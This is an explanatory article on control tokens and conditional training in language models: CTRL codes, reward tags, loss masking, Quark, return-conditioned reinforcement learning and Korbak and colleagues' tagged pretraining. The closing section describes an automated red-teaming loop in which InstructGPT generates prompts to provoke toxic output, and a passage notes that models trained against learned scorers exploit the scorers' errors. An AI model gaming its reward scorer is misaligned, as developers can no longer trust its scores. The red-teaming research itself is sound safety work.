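# Control Tokens and Conditional Training in Language Models: Reward Tags, Backtracking Tokens and Tokens Tied to Knowledge

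## What is a control token, and how is a model trained on one?

A control token is a symbol that developers add to a language model's text to mark a property of that text or signal an action to take. The model's output comes to depend on the token. The property might be the source of a passage, its quality, or the kind of knowledge it contains. As an example of an action, one token makes the surrounding software discard everything the model has written so far. Developers can usually add these tokens to the training documents and train the model with the same algorithm as before, which researchers call conditional training.

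### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and the like. As Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, explains, the most popular kind of model estimates the probability of a text by predicting each token from the ones before it. The chain rule of probability allows this for any sequence:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

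The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the training text. A token that the model predicted with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one predicted with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. To generate text, software draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats.

The model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, so a symbol in first position is an input to every later prediction. If the symbol reliably appears before rude sentences in the training data, using it lowers the loss, and training adjusts the parameters accordingly. A symbol placed at random carries no information about what follows, so using it doesn't lower the loss. After training, putting the first kind of symbol before the model's output makes rude sentences more likely, and a symbol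 that preceded polite sentences has the opposite effect.

### CTRL: codes for source and genre

The best-known early example at scale is CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model from Salesforce's research arm. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019, *CTRL*) trained it on 140 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news archives, 45 Reddit forums and other collections. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* reports more than 50 control codes. Labeling the text took almost no work, because whoever collects a corpus already knows where each part came from.

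Keskar and colleagues cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, each from a single domain, and put the code for that domain in first position. Every slice of a Gutenberg novel therefore began with the code Books, including slices from the middle of a chapter. Finer codes went into the running text with no such privilege, often at the start of a document: a star rating from 1.0 to 5.0 before a review, a title marker before a Reddit post, the web address before a page from the open web. With c for the code, the model learned

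p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

so that even the first word had something to depend on.

Given the same prompt, the model wrote in a different genre when the code changed. After the words "A knife", the code Horror (text from a forum for scary stories) led to a scream and a spider, while the code Reviews led to a satisfied customer whose husband cuts up his own meat. A rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. Web addresses gave control over details that no one had labelled by hand. Keskar and colleagues invented news addresses ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" that differed only in the year, and the generated stories featured Bush for 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018. These samples are good evidence that codes can steer a model, but the paper does not count how often the output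 matched the code, so it is unclear how reliably they do.

CTRL can also rank the domains that would most probably have produced a given text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a control code c given a text x, p(c | x), is proportional to p(x | c) · p(c). Keskar and colleagues gave all domains equal prior weight because the true proportions favoured the largest collections too heavily. Even a change in punctuation can alter the rankings: "Global warming is a lie." was ranked as most typical of a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop, the top match was a forum for simple explanations. Keskar and colleagues warn against reading the rankings as a measure of truth, because the codes capture correlations between sources and wording.

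### New symbols in an old vocabulary

A model has a fixed vocabulary, and a program called the tokenizer splits any input into entries from it. Most entries stand for bits of ordinary text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) defines special tokens as those with an assigned meaning beyond representing text, such as marking the end of a document or separating the turns of a dialogue. Chat models depend on them. In the Llama and Qwen families, which *Breaking the Block* (2025) tabulates, one special token opens a turn or its header and another closes the turn. The word between them that names the speaker is an ordinary vocabulary entry.

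A control token can be ordinary text or a dedicated special token. CTRL's ratings and web addresses were ordinary text whose position and relation to the following text were consistent. Later work mostly uses special tokens, partly because they cannot occur in a document by accident.

For each token in its vocabulary, a model stores an embedding, a vector of numbers that it looks up whenever the token occurs in its input. Adding a token requires a new embedding and, as *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) points out, an extended output layer, which computes a score for every token the model could write next. (CTRL used the same vectors for the embeddings and the output layer.) A new token therefore has some probability of appearing in the output as soon as it is added, even if its designers don't want the model to write it.

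When a model is trained from scratch, every token's embedding starts as random numbers, including the control token's. Adding a control token to a trained model is more delicate because the other tokens already have trained embeddings. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026), a study of adding vocabulary for Amharic and Tigrinya, warns that starting with random values can destabilise training and that starting with zeros biases the vector's size. The study instead starts each new token at the average of all existing embeddings. The drawback is that all the new tokens start with the same vector, and only further training makes them different.

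*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) added a "good" tag and a "bad" tag to existing models, starting the tags' vectors at the average of the existing tokens' vectors plus a little random noise. Another option is to start near the vectors of tokens with a related job. *PyroDash* (2026) adds a token that a small model uses to hand its work over to a larger one. It starts the token's vectors close to those of full stops, line breaks and end-of-text markers, where a handover would naturally fall, and trains the token's own vectors before the model learns when to use them. It is also common to average the vectors of the pieces into which the old tokenizer would split the new token, but *Token Distillation* (2025) observes that the pieces can reveal little about the whole ("palatable" breaks into "pal", "at" and "able"). The pieces would presumably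 reveal even less about a control token with an arbitrary spelling.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles that each token has in training, which helps in following most of the later designs. The token is first a target, which the model learns to predict from the tokens before it, and then context, which the model learns to use in predicting the tokens after it. The token's own loss records only its role as a target.

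Loss masking switches off that first role for chosen tokens. Write the loss as

L = − Σ mᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

with mᵢ equal to 1 for ordinary tokens and 0 for masked ones. A masked token drops out of the sum at its own position but stays behind the bar in every later term. The model still learns from its presence, and nothing trains the model to write it. A control token works from the other side: it leaves the targets as they were and changes the context in which the model predicts them.

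Designers can combine the two tools in different ways. Korbak and colleagues masked nothing and computed the loss on the tags as well as the sentences. Their model therefore also learned to predict the next tag, and they had to block stray tags when generating ordinary prose. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) mask the control token so that their model reads it without learning to emit it. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) mask the unsafe text when fine-tuning on example answers, but keep the control token as a target because the model must write it.

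### Where in training the token comes in

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The parameters start out random, and the model learns to predict the next token across a huge, varied body of text. CTRL was trained with its control codes from the start of this stage. Continued pretraining applies the same objective to an already pretrained model, using new documents, often from a narrower field.

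Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen answers to prompts. The loss is still next-token loss, but it commonly counts only the answer, with the prompt masked. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The pairs can teach a model when to use a control token and when not to, which is hard to teach with good examples alone.

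A last method of adjustment, logit bias, involves no training. Before the model picks each token, its output layer gives every possible token a score, or logit. A token's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A logit bias is a number that the operator adds to one token's score. Adding b multiplies that token's odds by eᵇ, so a bias of −5 reduces a probability of 50% to about 0.7%, and a bias of minus infinity rules the token out. Operators can use this to make a model write a control token more or less often, but it has no effect on a token that someone else puts into the input.

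### Three kinds of token and four questions

Three made-up lines of training text show how different the uses can be. Capitals in square brackets stand for the control tokens.

> [GOOD] The museum opens at nine. [BAD] Only a moron would pay to get in.

> To get into your neighbour's car, first take a [RESET] I can't help with breaking into a car.

> Vaccines prepare the body for an infection. [INO] To make the virus spread faster, …

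The tags in the first line record how an automatic scorer rated each sentence. The token in the second line retracts the text before it, so the answer the user receives omits that text. The token in the third line marks the start of a hazardous sentence in an otherwise harmless passage, and the provider later runs the model without that token. Four questions help classify these and other designs.

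1. **To what does training bind the token?** CTRL's codes followed the true source of the text, so there was little room for error. A reward tag follows a scorer's number. If the scorer marks down all swearing, friendly or not, then the "bad" tag comes to mean swearing, whatever its designers had in mind.

2. **Who writes it at inference, that is, when the finished model is in use?** It may be the trainer's software, the user or the model. A token that a user can write is also open to an attacker. Lee and colleagues assume a provider who keeps the weights private and controls the tokenizer. If the public tokenizer lacks the token, a user who types out its name sends five ordinary fragments, which for the model are a different input.

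3. **Does training teach the model to produce it?** For a reset token it has to. Elsewhere it can happen as a side effect: CTRL's review of the knife contains a line reading "Rating: 4.0" that nobody had typed, since ratings were part of the text it had learned to predict.

4. **What does the model do without it?** CTRL has no clear answer, because every sequence in its training began with a code. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged at random, on the guess that a model trained only on tagged text would find plain text unfamiliar.

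The fourth question has some mathematics behind it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, consider a model whose training text came from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, with no label on either. To predict the next token, the model has to infer the source f from the context:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

with the sum running over the two sources. Suppose that "lol" has a probability of 2% in a Reddit passage and 0.01% in a Wikipedia one. If the context makes Reddit 10% likely, the model gives "lol" about 0.2%. A few chatty sentences that raise Reddit to 90% take it to 1.8%. Castillo and colleagues conclude that the belief about the source belongs to whoever writes the context. A reliable label takes that belief out of the calculation, and with the Wikipedia label in place "lol" stays at 0.01% however chatty the context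 becomes. That is the ideal case, though. A control token in the text stream is itself only more context, and a model that has rarely met a label at odds with the words around it may well go by the words.

A model can be trained on how to respond when the token is absent. Lee and colleagues train their model on the same hazardous questions twice, with an answer when the token is present and a refusal when it is absent.

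## Why does conditioning on a reward score change what a model writes?

In the Wikipedia and Reddit example, a label settled which source the text came from and so changed the probability of the next word. A reward tag works by the same arithmetic, with a scorer's verdict in place of the source. Suppose developers put a "good" tag before every training segment whose reward score reaches a threshold and a "bad" tag before every other segment. The loss is lowest when the model's predictions match how often each continuation follows each tag in the data. Korbak writes the target for text under the good tag as

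p(x | good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)

Here p(x) is the frequency of the segment x in ordinary text, p(good | x) is the chance that the scorer passes it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by p(good), the share of all segments that pass, makes the two sides equal. This is Bayes' rule, with ordinary text as the prior and the scorer's result as the evidence.

For a single token, the rule becomes

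p(next | so far, good) = p(next | so far) · p(good | so far, next) / p(good | so far)

The sentence "Only a moron would pay to get in" shows how a tag changes word probabilities. Suppose "moron" follows "Only a" 1% of the time in ordinary text, and the scorer passes 90% of sentences that begin "Only a" but just 5% of those that begin "Only a moron". Under the good tag, the probability of "moron" after "Only a" is then 1% × 5% / 90%, or about 0.06%, an eighteenth of what it was. A word that doesn't affect the chance of passing keeps its old probability. The scorer isn't used while the model writes, because the model has already learned from the tagged examples which words tend to follow each tag.

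### An example with an imperfect scorer

Suppose that 4% of segments are toxic, and that the scorer catches 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 segments:

| | Toxic | Clean | Total | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tag | 40 | 9,120 | 9,160 | 0.44% |
| Bad tag | 360 | 480 | 840 | 43% |

Toxicity falls from 4% to about 0.44% under the good tag. Under the bad tag it is only about 43%, because clean text is so much more common than toxic text that most of the text with that tag is clean text labeled by mistake.

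Writing the result as odds shows which of the scorer's errors matters more:

odds of toxic under the good tag = (4 / 96) · (share of toxic missed / share of clean passed) = (4 / 96) · (0.10 / 0.95)

Halving the scorer's miss rate from 10% to 5% halves the toxicity from 0.44% to 0.22%, while removing every false alarm only lowers it to 0.41%. The scorer's misses therefore set a minimum level of toxicity, and more training on the same tags brings a model closer to that minimum but doesn't train it to go below.

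The missed segments are also unlikely to be a random tenth of the toxic ones. A scorer that relies on rude words will miss politely worded contempt. If the scorer always labels a given segment the same way, every segment that passes becomes 1/0.916, or about 1.09, times as likely under the good tag as in ordinary text, so polite contempt becomes slightly more common. A test that uses the same scorer cannot detect this increase, and Korbak and colleagues judged their models' output with the scorers that had produced the tags.

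### What tagging adds to filtering

A developer could instead delete the 840 flagged segments and train on the remaining 9,160. The target would be the same p(x | good), with the same 0.44% of toxic text. In practice the two targets differ a little. The filter that Korbak and colleagues compared with tagging drops whole documents whose average score is too low, so a long, harmless article with one toxic sentence stays in whole. They also repeated the surviving documents several times so that the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the others.

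The bigger difference between tagging and filtering is that tagging keeps the flagged text in the training set, so the model can still learn grammar, facts and style from it. Korbak and colleagues argue that good text is already scarce, and that a less varied training set can make a model less robust and amplify social biases. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison for agents that learn from recorded behaviour. Imitating only the best tenth of N recordings leaves N/10 examples to learn from, while conditioning on the score uses all N. Conditioning should work better if the poor recordings still contain useful information. The drawback is that the model must also represent how behaviour varies with the score, which may take a larger model. By this reasoning, a filter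 that keeps 92% of the text loses little useful information, but the loss grows as the filter gets stricter.

The flagged text also serves as context, which is arguably the more important benefit. For example, someone in a forum thread might post an insult, and a moderator might calmly ask everyone to stick to the topic. With a bad tag on the insult and a good tag on the reply, the model learns to write a good segment after a bad one. It can't learn this if the thread is deleted, and deleting only the insult removes what the moderator was replying to. A model trained on filtered text would therefore have few examples of responses to abuse, while one trained on untagged text would have many, though in a good share of them the next post is presumably another insult.

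### The exponential weight in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the more usual way to train a model on scores. The model generates text, a scorer rates it, and training makes highly rated text more likely. Korbak points out that if the average score is the only objective, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single text with the highest score. This holds even if the scorer is perfect. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀:

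J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

E is the average over texts x that the new model π generates, r(x) is the reward score and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x) / π₀(x)) over the same texts. Putting both terms under one average gives

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(x) / (π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)) ) ]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between π and the distribution

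π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the optimum.

Tagging and penalised reinforcement learning therefore have targets of the same form, the original distribution times a weight. Korbak treats both as Bayesian conditioning, with exp(r(x)) as the probability that a text is acceptable (assuming scores of zero or below). But with a consistent scorer, the good tag gives a weight of 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it, while the exponential weight rises smoothly with the score. For example, suppose the score is minus the estimated probability that a text is toxic, the threshold is −0.5 and β is 0.1. The good tag then gives texts with toxicity estimates of 1% and 49% the same weight and excludes one at 51%. The exponential weight is only about 1.2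 times as large at 49% as at 51%, but about 120 times as large at 1% as at 49%.

The hard threshold thus discards information about how good the passing text is. But a score far above the threshold brings no extra benefit, and conditioning on the tag can make a text at most 1/p(good) times as likely as before. That limit is 1.09 in the toxicity example and would be 100 if only the best 1% of segments earned the good tag. Reinforcement learning with a small β can make an odd text thousands of times more likely because the scorer overrates it, and Korbak notes that models trained against a learned scorer do exploit its errors. A tag with a lenient threshold improves the text less but leaves less room for that failure.

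The exponential weight doesn't require reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression, one of the methods Korbak and colleagues tested, multiplies each segment's ordinary training loss by exp(r/β) and uses no tags.

### From upside-down reinforcement learning to Quark

The idea of using a score as an input comes from research on agents that act in games and simulations. An agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The sum of its rewards over an episode is called the return. Many methods estimate the return of each possible action and choose the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed mapping rewards to actions instead of predicting them. As *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, a network learns by ordinary supervised training to predict which action led to a given reward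 in a given state. When the agent is in use, the operator sets the reward input to the maximum, and the agent takes the action the network predicts.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied this to the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each recorded episode becomes a sequence that lists the return still to come, the state and the action at each step, and the model learns to predict the actions. The operator then enters a desired return and subtracts rewards as they arrive. If the operator asks for 10 and the model collects 3, the next input is 7. The model learns only from existing recordings, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report that Decision Transformer matched or beat the leading offline methods of its class on Atari games and other standard tasks. *RvS* (2021) places such methods in a common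 framework where the condition can be a goal to reach or an average reward. Korbak draws a parallel with tagged pretraining, where the good tag replaces the desired return and a sentence replaces the action.

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) brought reward conditioning to the fine-tuning of language models and added a loop. In their main experiment, they tried to make GPT-2, a 2019 model, less toxic, using 85,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text and scores from Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity rater. The loop works as follows.

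1. The model writes a continuation for each prompt.
2. Perspective scores the continuations, and they go into a pool with their prompts and scores.
3. Software sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into five equal bins, each with its own reward token.
4. The model trains on text from all five bins, with the bin's token in the input. A KL penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the original GPT-2.
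5. The model writes new continuations with the top bin's token in front of each prompt. These join the pool, and the process repeats from step 2.

The bins are relative, so the meaning of the top token shifts as the pool improves. At first it marks the best fifth of what GPT-2 writes, and later the best fifth of a pool that already contains better text. One round of conditioning on the best fifth can make a text at most five times as likely, but repeated rounds can raise its probability much more.

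Lu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per test prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 52% for GPT-2 to 3.5% for Quark and 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Quark also reduced fluency less than PPO did. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 11.3 to 12.5 with Quark and to 14.3 with PPO. However, the toxicity figures come from the same service that supplied the rewards. When human raters compared pairs of outputs on these prompts, they judged Quark's less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%, but Quark and PPO tied at 12% each. On prompts from a different dataset of stories, Quark led PPO by 15% to 8%. There is good evidence that Quark is less toxic than GPT-2, but the evidence that it is less toxic than PPO is weaker than it appears from the automatic scores.

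Lu and colleagues also tested Quark with parts of the method removed. When all the samples came from the original GPT-2, so that the model never built on its own improvements, the chance of a toxic continuation on validation prompts was 18.3%, compared with 3.5% for the full method. Much of Quark's effect therefore comes from repeatedly sampling from the updated model, which does not happen when tagging a fixed body of text. Training on only the best bin, in effect a strict filter, cut toxicity further, to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and a measure of word-pair variety fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of top-scoring texts. This supports keeping low-scoring text in training, at least when the alternative is discarding four fifths of the data.

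Using more bins also lowered toxicity and slightly reduced language quality, as one would expect if a smaller top bin allows a larger shift. Lu and colleagues add that developers could delete the embeddings of the low-scoring tokens before releasing a model, so that no one could directly request text from the toxic bins.

### Luck, coverage and scores beyond the data

Conditioning on a score selects whatever tended to accompany that score in the past, which isn't always what causes it. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a game that offers three actions. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of them pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The recorded players chose each action equally often. Among the episodes with a return of 1, a third come from that gamble and two thirds from the safe action, so a model conditioned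 on a return of 1 copies those proportions. Its average return is

(1/3) · (−2.5) + (2/3) · 1 = −0.17

The operator asks for a reward of 1 but gets a loss on average. More data does not help, because the model already models the winning episodes accurately, and those episodes exclude every gamble that failed.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, conditioning reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no information about how chance events in it turned out. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into clusters and trains the sorting so that the cluster label doesn't help a second network predict chance events. The model then conditions on the average return of the cluster instead of the return of the single episode. This raised the best average return from about zero to the maximum of 1 in the gambling game, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in a simplified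 version of the puzzle game 2048. Increasing the data for 2048 from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve plain return conditioning. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) cites published counter-examples in which randomness can also make training diverge for agents that keep collecting new episodes as they learn.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound that combines luck with a second problem, coverage. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the largest chance, at any step, that the environment departs from its predictable behaviour, and let α be the share of recorded episodes that reach the requested return. If the operator lowers the request as rewards come in, then

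requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

In a fully predictable environment, ε is zero and the agent delivers what the operator requested, as long as some recordings reached that target. With ten steps, 1% randomness and a target that a tenth of recordings reach, the bound on the shortfall is 12. Since no episode can earn more than 10, this bound guarantees no reward at all. It describes the worst case, and results on real tasks can be much better.

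Poor data coverage causes problems even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one with four states where learning the right first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode. For twenty steps, that is ten billion episodes. It takes so many because the recorded behaviour almost never reaches the only returns that identify the right action.

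A related weakness is that return conditioning generally can't stitch, which means combining a good beginning from one recording with a good ending from another. The model learns from the totals of whole episodes, and no recorded episode contains both parts. Dynamic programming can join them because it works out the value of each state from the states that follow it. In benchmark tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, dynamic programming did clearly better on mazes where the recorded behaviour was erratic. The Decision Transformer did best on a task with only 25 high-quality human demonstrations.

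The operator can also request a score that no recording reached. The rule p(x | score) = p(x) · p(score | x) / p(score) then gives zero divided by zero, so the data do not determine an answer and the network has to extrapolate. It may extrapolate well if behaviour changes smoothly with the score, but neither the training data nor the theory guarantees this. Operators can easily make this mistake with a Decision Transformer, because it accepts any number as its target. They can't make it with two tags, since both occur in training, but they also can't ask for text much better than the threshold requires. Quark overcomes this limit by generating better text first and then giving it the top token.

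### Which objections apply to language?

Tagged pretraining on plain text avoids most of these problems. The scorer judges each segment as written, so chance events after the writing can't affect the score. If about 92% of segments carry the good tag, the model has plenty of good examples to learn from. Because each segment has its own tag, the model can string good segments together even if few training documents were good throughout. But this works only to the extent that segments can be judged separately. Korbak and colleagues note that in their Python style task, whether a line breaks the rules depends partly on earlier lines. Tags on single lines would be even less informative about whether a whole program works.

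Some luck remains even in plain text, because the scorer makes mistakes. The 40 toxic segments that passed in the worked example are like the gambles that paid off, and the model learns to produce them for the same reason. Scoring for factual accuracy would add another kind of luck. A date the writer guessed correctly gets the same good tag as one the writer knew, so the tag may teach a model to guess confidently when it should admit doubt.

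Dialogue is more exposed to luck because a speaker can't control the replies, and Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with real randomness. Suppose developers tag whole support conversations by whether the customer left satisfied. Advice to wipe a hard drive without a backup will earn the good tag whenever the customer had nothing important on it. Scoring each answer on its merits, before the customer replies, removes most of this luck. Quark avoids this problem because it treats each continuation as a single action with an immediate score. Averaging the outcomes of many conversations that contained similar advice would also help, and the approach would be similar to ESPER's.

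Agents that browse the web or run programs over many steps face all these objections together. Websites and tools respond unpredictably, and successful recordings become rarer as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time and has to get all twenty right, about 1% of its runs succeed. Most of the useful material is then in failed runs that began well, so stitching would matter most here. Researchers are still working on these limits. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) addresses the theory, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls stitching "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers. The textbook covers variants designed to overcome this limitation, such as QDT and Elastic DT, but its worked application is the control of drones and networks, so the variants' value for language model agents remains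 an open question.

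## What did pretraining with good and bad tokens achieve?

Reward tags ought to work best on plain text, where a scorer can judge each sentence as it stands. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tested them on such text by training small language models from scratch with a good or bad tag before almost every segment. They compared these models with models trained in five other ways. On the toxicity task, tagging cut the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the tagged model did about as well as an ordinary one on tests of language understanding. However, other methods did better on some tests, and the same program both assigned the tags and measured the toxicity.

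### Three tasks and three scorers

Every model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the right amount for that size according to published scaling laws. Two tasks used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The third used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

Korbak and colleagues scored toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. It estimates the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and the reward is the negative of that probability. Because Detoxify was trained on short comments, they split their documents into sentences before scoring them.

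For personal information, the program Scrubadub counted items such as email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and web addresses, along with the names of people, places and organisations. The score is minus the number of items per character. This is a very broad definition of a privacy leak, since even "Einstein was born in Ulm" contains two items.

The Python task used pycodestyle, which checks code against PEP 8, Python's official style guide. Each line's score is the negative of its number of violations per character. The score does not measure whether the code runs correctly.

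### How the tags went in

For a document with segments x¹, …, xⁿ and tags c¹, …, cⁿ, conditional training maximises

log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

Korbak and colleagues' released code uses the same loss function for the tagged and plain models. They found that tagging each segment worked substantially better than the earlier method of putting one tag at the start of a document.

The tags' meaning depends on the threshold used to assign them. In the toxicity task, a sentence got the good tag only if Detoxify rated its probability of being toxic at 0.056% or less. Replying to readers on the forum LessWrong, Korbak and colleagues said that only about the safest 5% of sentences received the good tag. The other 95% received the bad tag, so it covered ordinary prose as well as abuse. With so few sentences tagged good, conditioning on the good tag can make a sentence up to 20 times as likely.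 A model that follows the good tag therefore imitates the 5% of text that Detoxify rates least toxic, rather than just avoiding the worst text.

For the other two tasks the threshold was zero, so a segment got the bad tag if it contained even one detected item or style violation. Korbak and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose among them based on the scores of the text the trained models wrote and how closely the models resembled GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI.

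To generate text, their software gave the model an end-of-text marker and the good tag, then let it write 10 to 128 tokens. For toxicity and personal information, it also set the probability of both tags to zero from then on, so the model could not tag its own sentences and the single tag at the start had to influence the whole sample. For Python, the software blocked only the bad tag, so the model could write a good tag before each new line. The software removed these tags afterwards.

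### The competing methods

The tagged models competed with models trained in these ways:

- Plain training ignores the scores and learns to predict all the text.
- Filtering drops low-scoring documents. For toxicity, it kept the best 25% and went through them four times.
- Unlikelihood training treats segments above the threshold normally. Below it, the objective for each token becomes α · log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the model learns to make that token less likely.
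- Reward-weighted regression gives each segment the exponential weight exp(r/β).
- Advantage-weighted regression replaces r with r − V, where V is the model's own estimate of the score. A polite sentence counts for more where the model expected a rude one.

The settings affect how much these comparisons can show. In the toxicity task β was 1, so reward-weighted regression gave the most toxic possible sentence 37% of the weight of a perfectly clean one. For the other two tasks β was 10. Going by the printed formula, a sentence with one personal item in 50 characters then keeps 99.8% of its weight, which is hardly different from plain training. For unlikelihood, α was 1 on toxicity and personal information but only 0.01 on Python style. Unlikelihood lowers the probability of every token in a rejected sentence, including words like "the" and "of". So few sentences were clean enough to meet the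 strict toxicity thresholds that this training probably pushed the model away from much harmless prose.

### Less toxic text, and what it cost

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and averaged the scores. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after plain training and 0.0011 after tagging, about 13 times lower. These are averages of Detoxify's probabilities, so 0.0141 doesn't mean that 1.41% of the samples were toxic. Tagging also improved the worst samples, lowering the expected highest score among 25 samples by a similar factor. With both tagging and filtering, scores fell throughout training without a clear plateau, which suggests that more data would have lowered them further.

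The main measure of ability was the KL divergence from GPT-3, which the team estimated on 4,096 short texts sampled from GPT-3. It is low when the small model assigns those texts nearly the same probability as GPT-3 does. For the code task, the texts came from Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on code. When testing the tagged model, the team put a good tag in front of each text. Models trained on scores tended to end up further from GPT-3 than plainly trained ones, but this is not entirely a flaw. GPT-3 learned to imitate web text, including toxic text, so learning to avoid toxic text itself makes a model diverge from GPT-3.

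On toxicity, tagging had both the best score and the smallest divergence among the methods that used the scorer. On the other two tasks, none of these methods beat tagging on both measures, whereas every other method was beaten on both by a single rival in at least one of the three tasks. In a figure caption, Korbak and colleagues call tagging strictly optimal for Python style too, but they report in the main text that filtering had the better style score.

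The other tests of ability don't depend on GPT-3. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and the tagged models were slightly more accurate than the plain ones on both text tasks. The other methods mostly reduced accuracy, especially on the toxicity task. Unlikelihood training matched plain training on the personal information task but did very badly on the toxicity task.

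GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model first gets some training on each test, so GLUE measures how useful its internal representations are and doesn't involve writing. These are the averages over eight tests:

| Training method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.1 | 72.1 |
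| Tags | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

An untrained network of the same shape scored 53.4 on GLUE, and OpenAI's own GPT-2 scored 76.0. Repeating the GLUE training moved the plain and tagged averages by 0.6 to 0.9 points, so the gaps between them are within the noise. But the repeats all started from the same pretrained models, so they don't measure how much results would vary between pretraining runs. The two weighted methods did badly on toxicity, though this may be due more to their batch size than to the weighting. They processed 1,024 sequences per update, compared with 64 for the others, so they had a sixteenth as many updates for the same number of tokens. On personal information, they used the smaller batches and did far better.

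Tagging did worse in programming. HumanEval gives a model short programming problems and runs its answers against test cases. All the methods that used style scores fell behind plain training, by more than in the language tests, and only filtering caught up, when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Filtering and both weighted methods matched or beat tagging. Part of the gap may be because Korbak and colleagues put one good tag at the front and then blocked both tags during the test, although the model had seen a tag before almost every line of code in training. A style tag also carries little information about whether code is correct, so there was no strong reason to expect a gain.

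The tagged models' vocabulary was somewhat less varied than the plain models', as one would expect from models that imitate a narrow part of the data, but their individual samples contained about as little repetition. Models trained with unlikelihood or the weighted methods had normal variety overall but slightly more repetition within a sample. None of the methods reduced the text to a few stock phrases.

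### Ten rounds of attack

So far the models had written without a prompt. To see what they would do when provoked, Korbak and colleagues automated the search for prompts that lead to bad output, a practice called red-teaming. They used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, as the attacker. The initial pool of prompts came from a dataset of toxic provocations for the first task and from the researchers for the other two. Each round of the search had three steps.

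1. The target model writes 512 responses to each new prompt, and the prompt's value u is their average badness according to the scorer.
2. Software picks four prompts from the pool, with probabilities proportional to exp(u/β).
3. InstructGPT sees those four as examples and writes 20 new prompts for the pool.

For toxicity β was 0.1, so a prompt whose responses had an average toxicity score of 0.9 was about 55 times as likely to be picked as one whose responses averaged 0.5. This quickly concentrated the search on the most effective prompts. The team ran ten rounds per search and repeated the search ten times for each model and task. For the tagged model, the good tag always came before the attacker's prompt, and the attacker could not change the tag.

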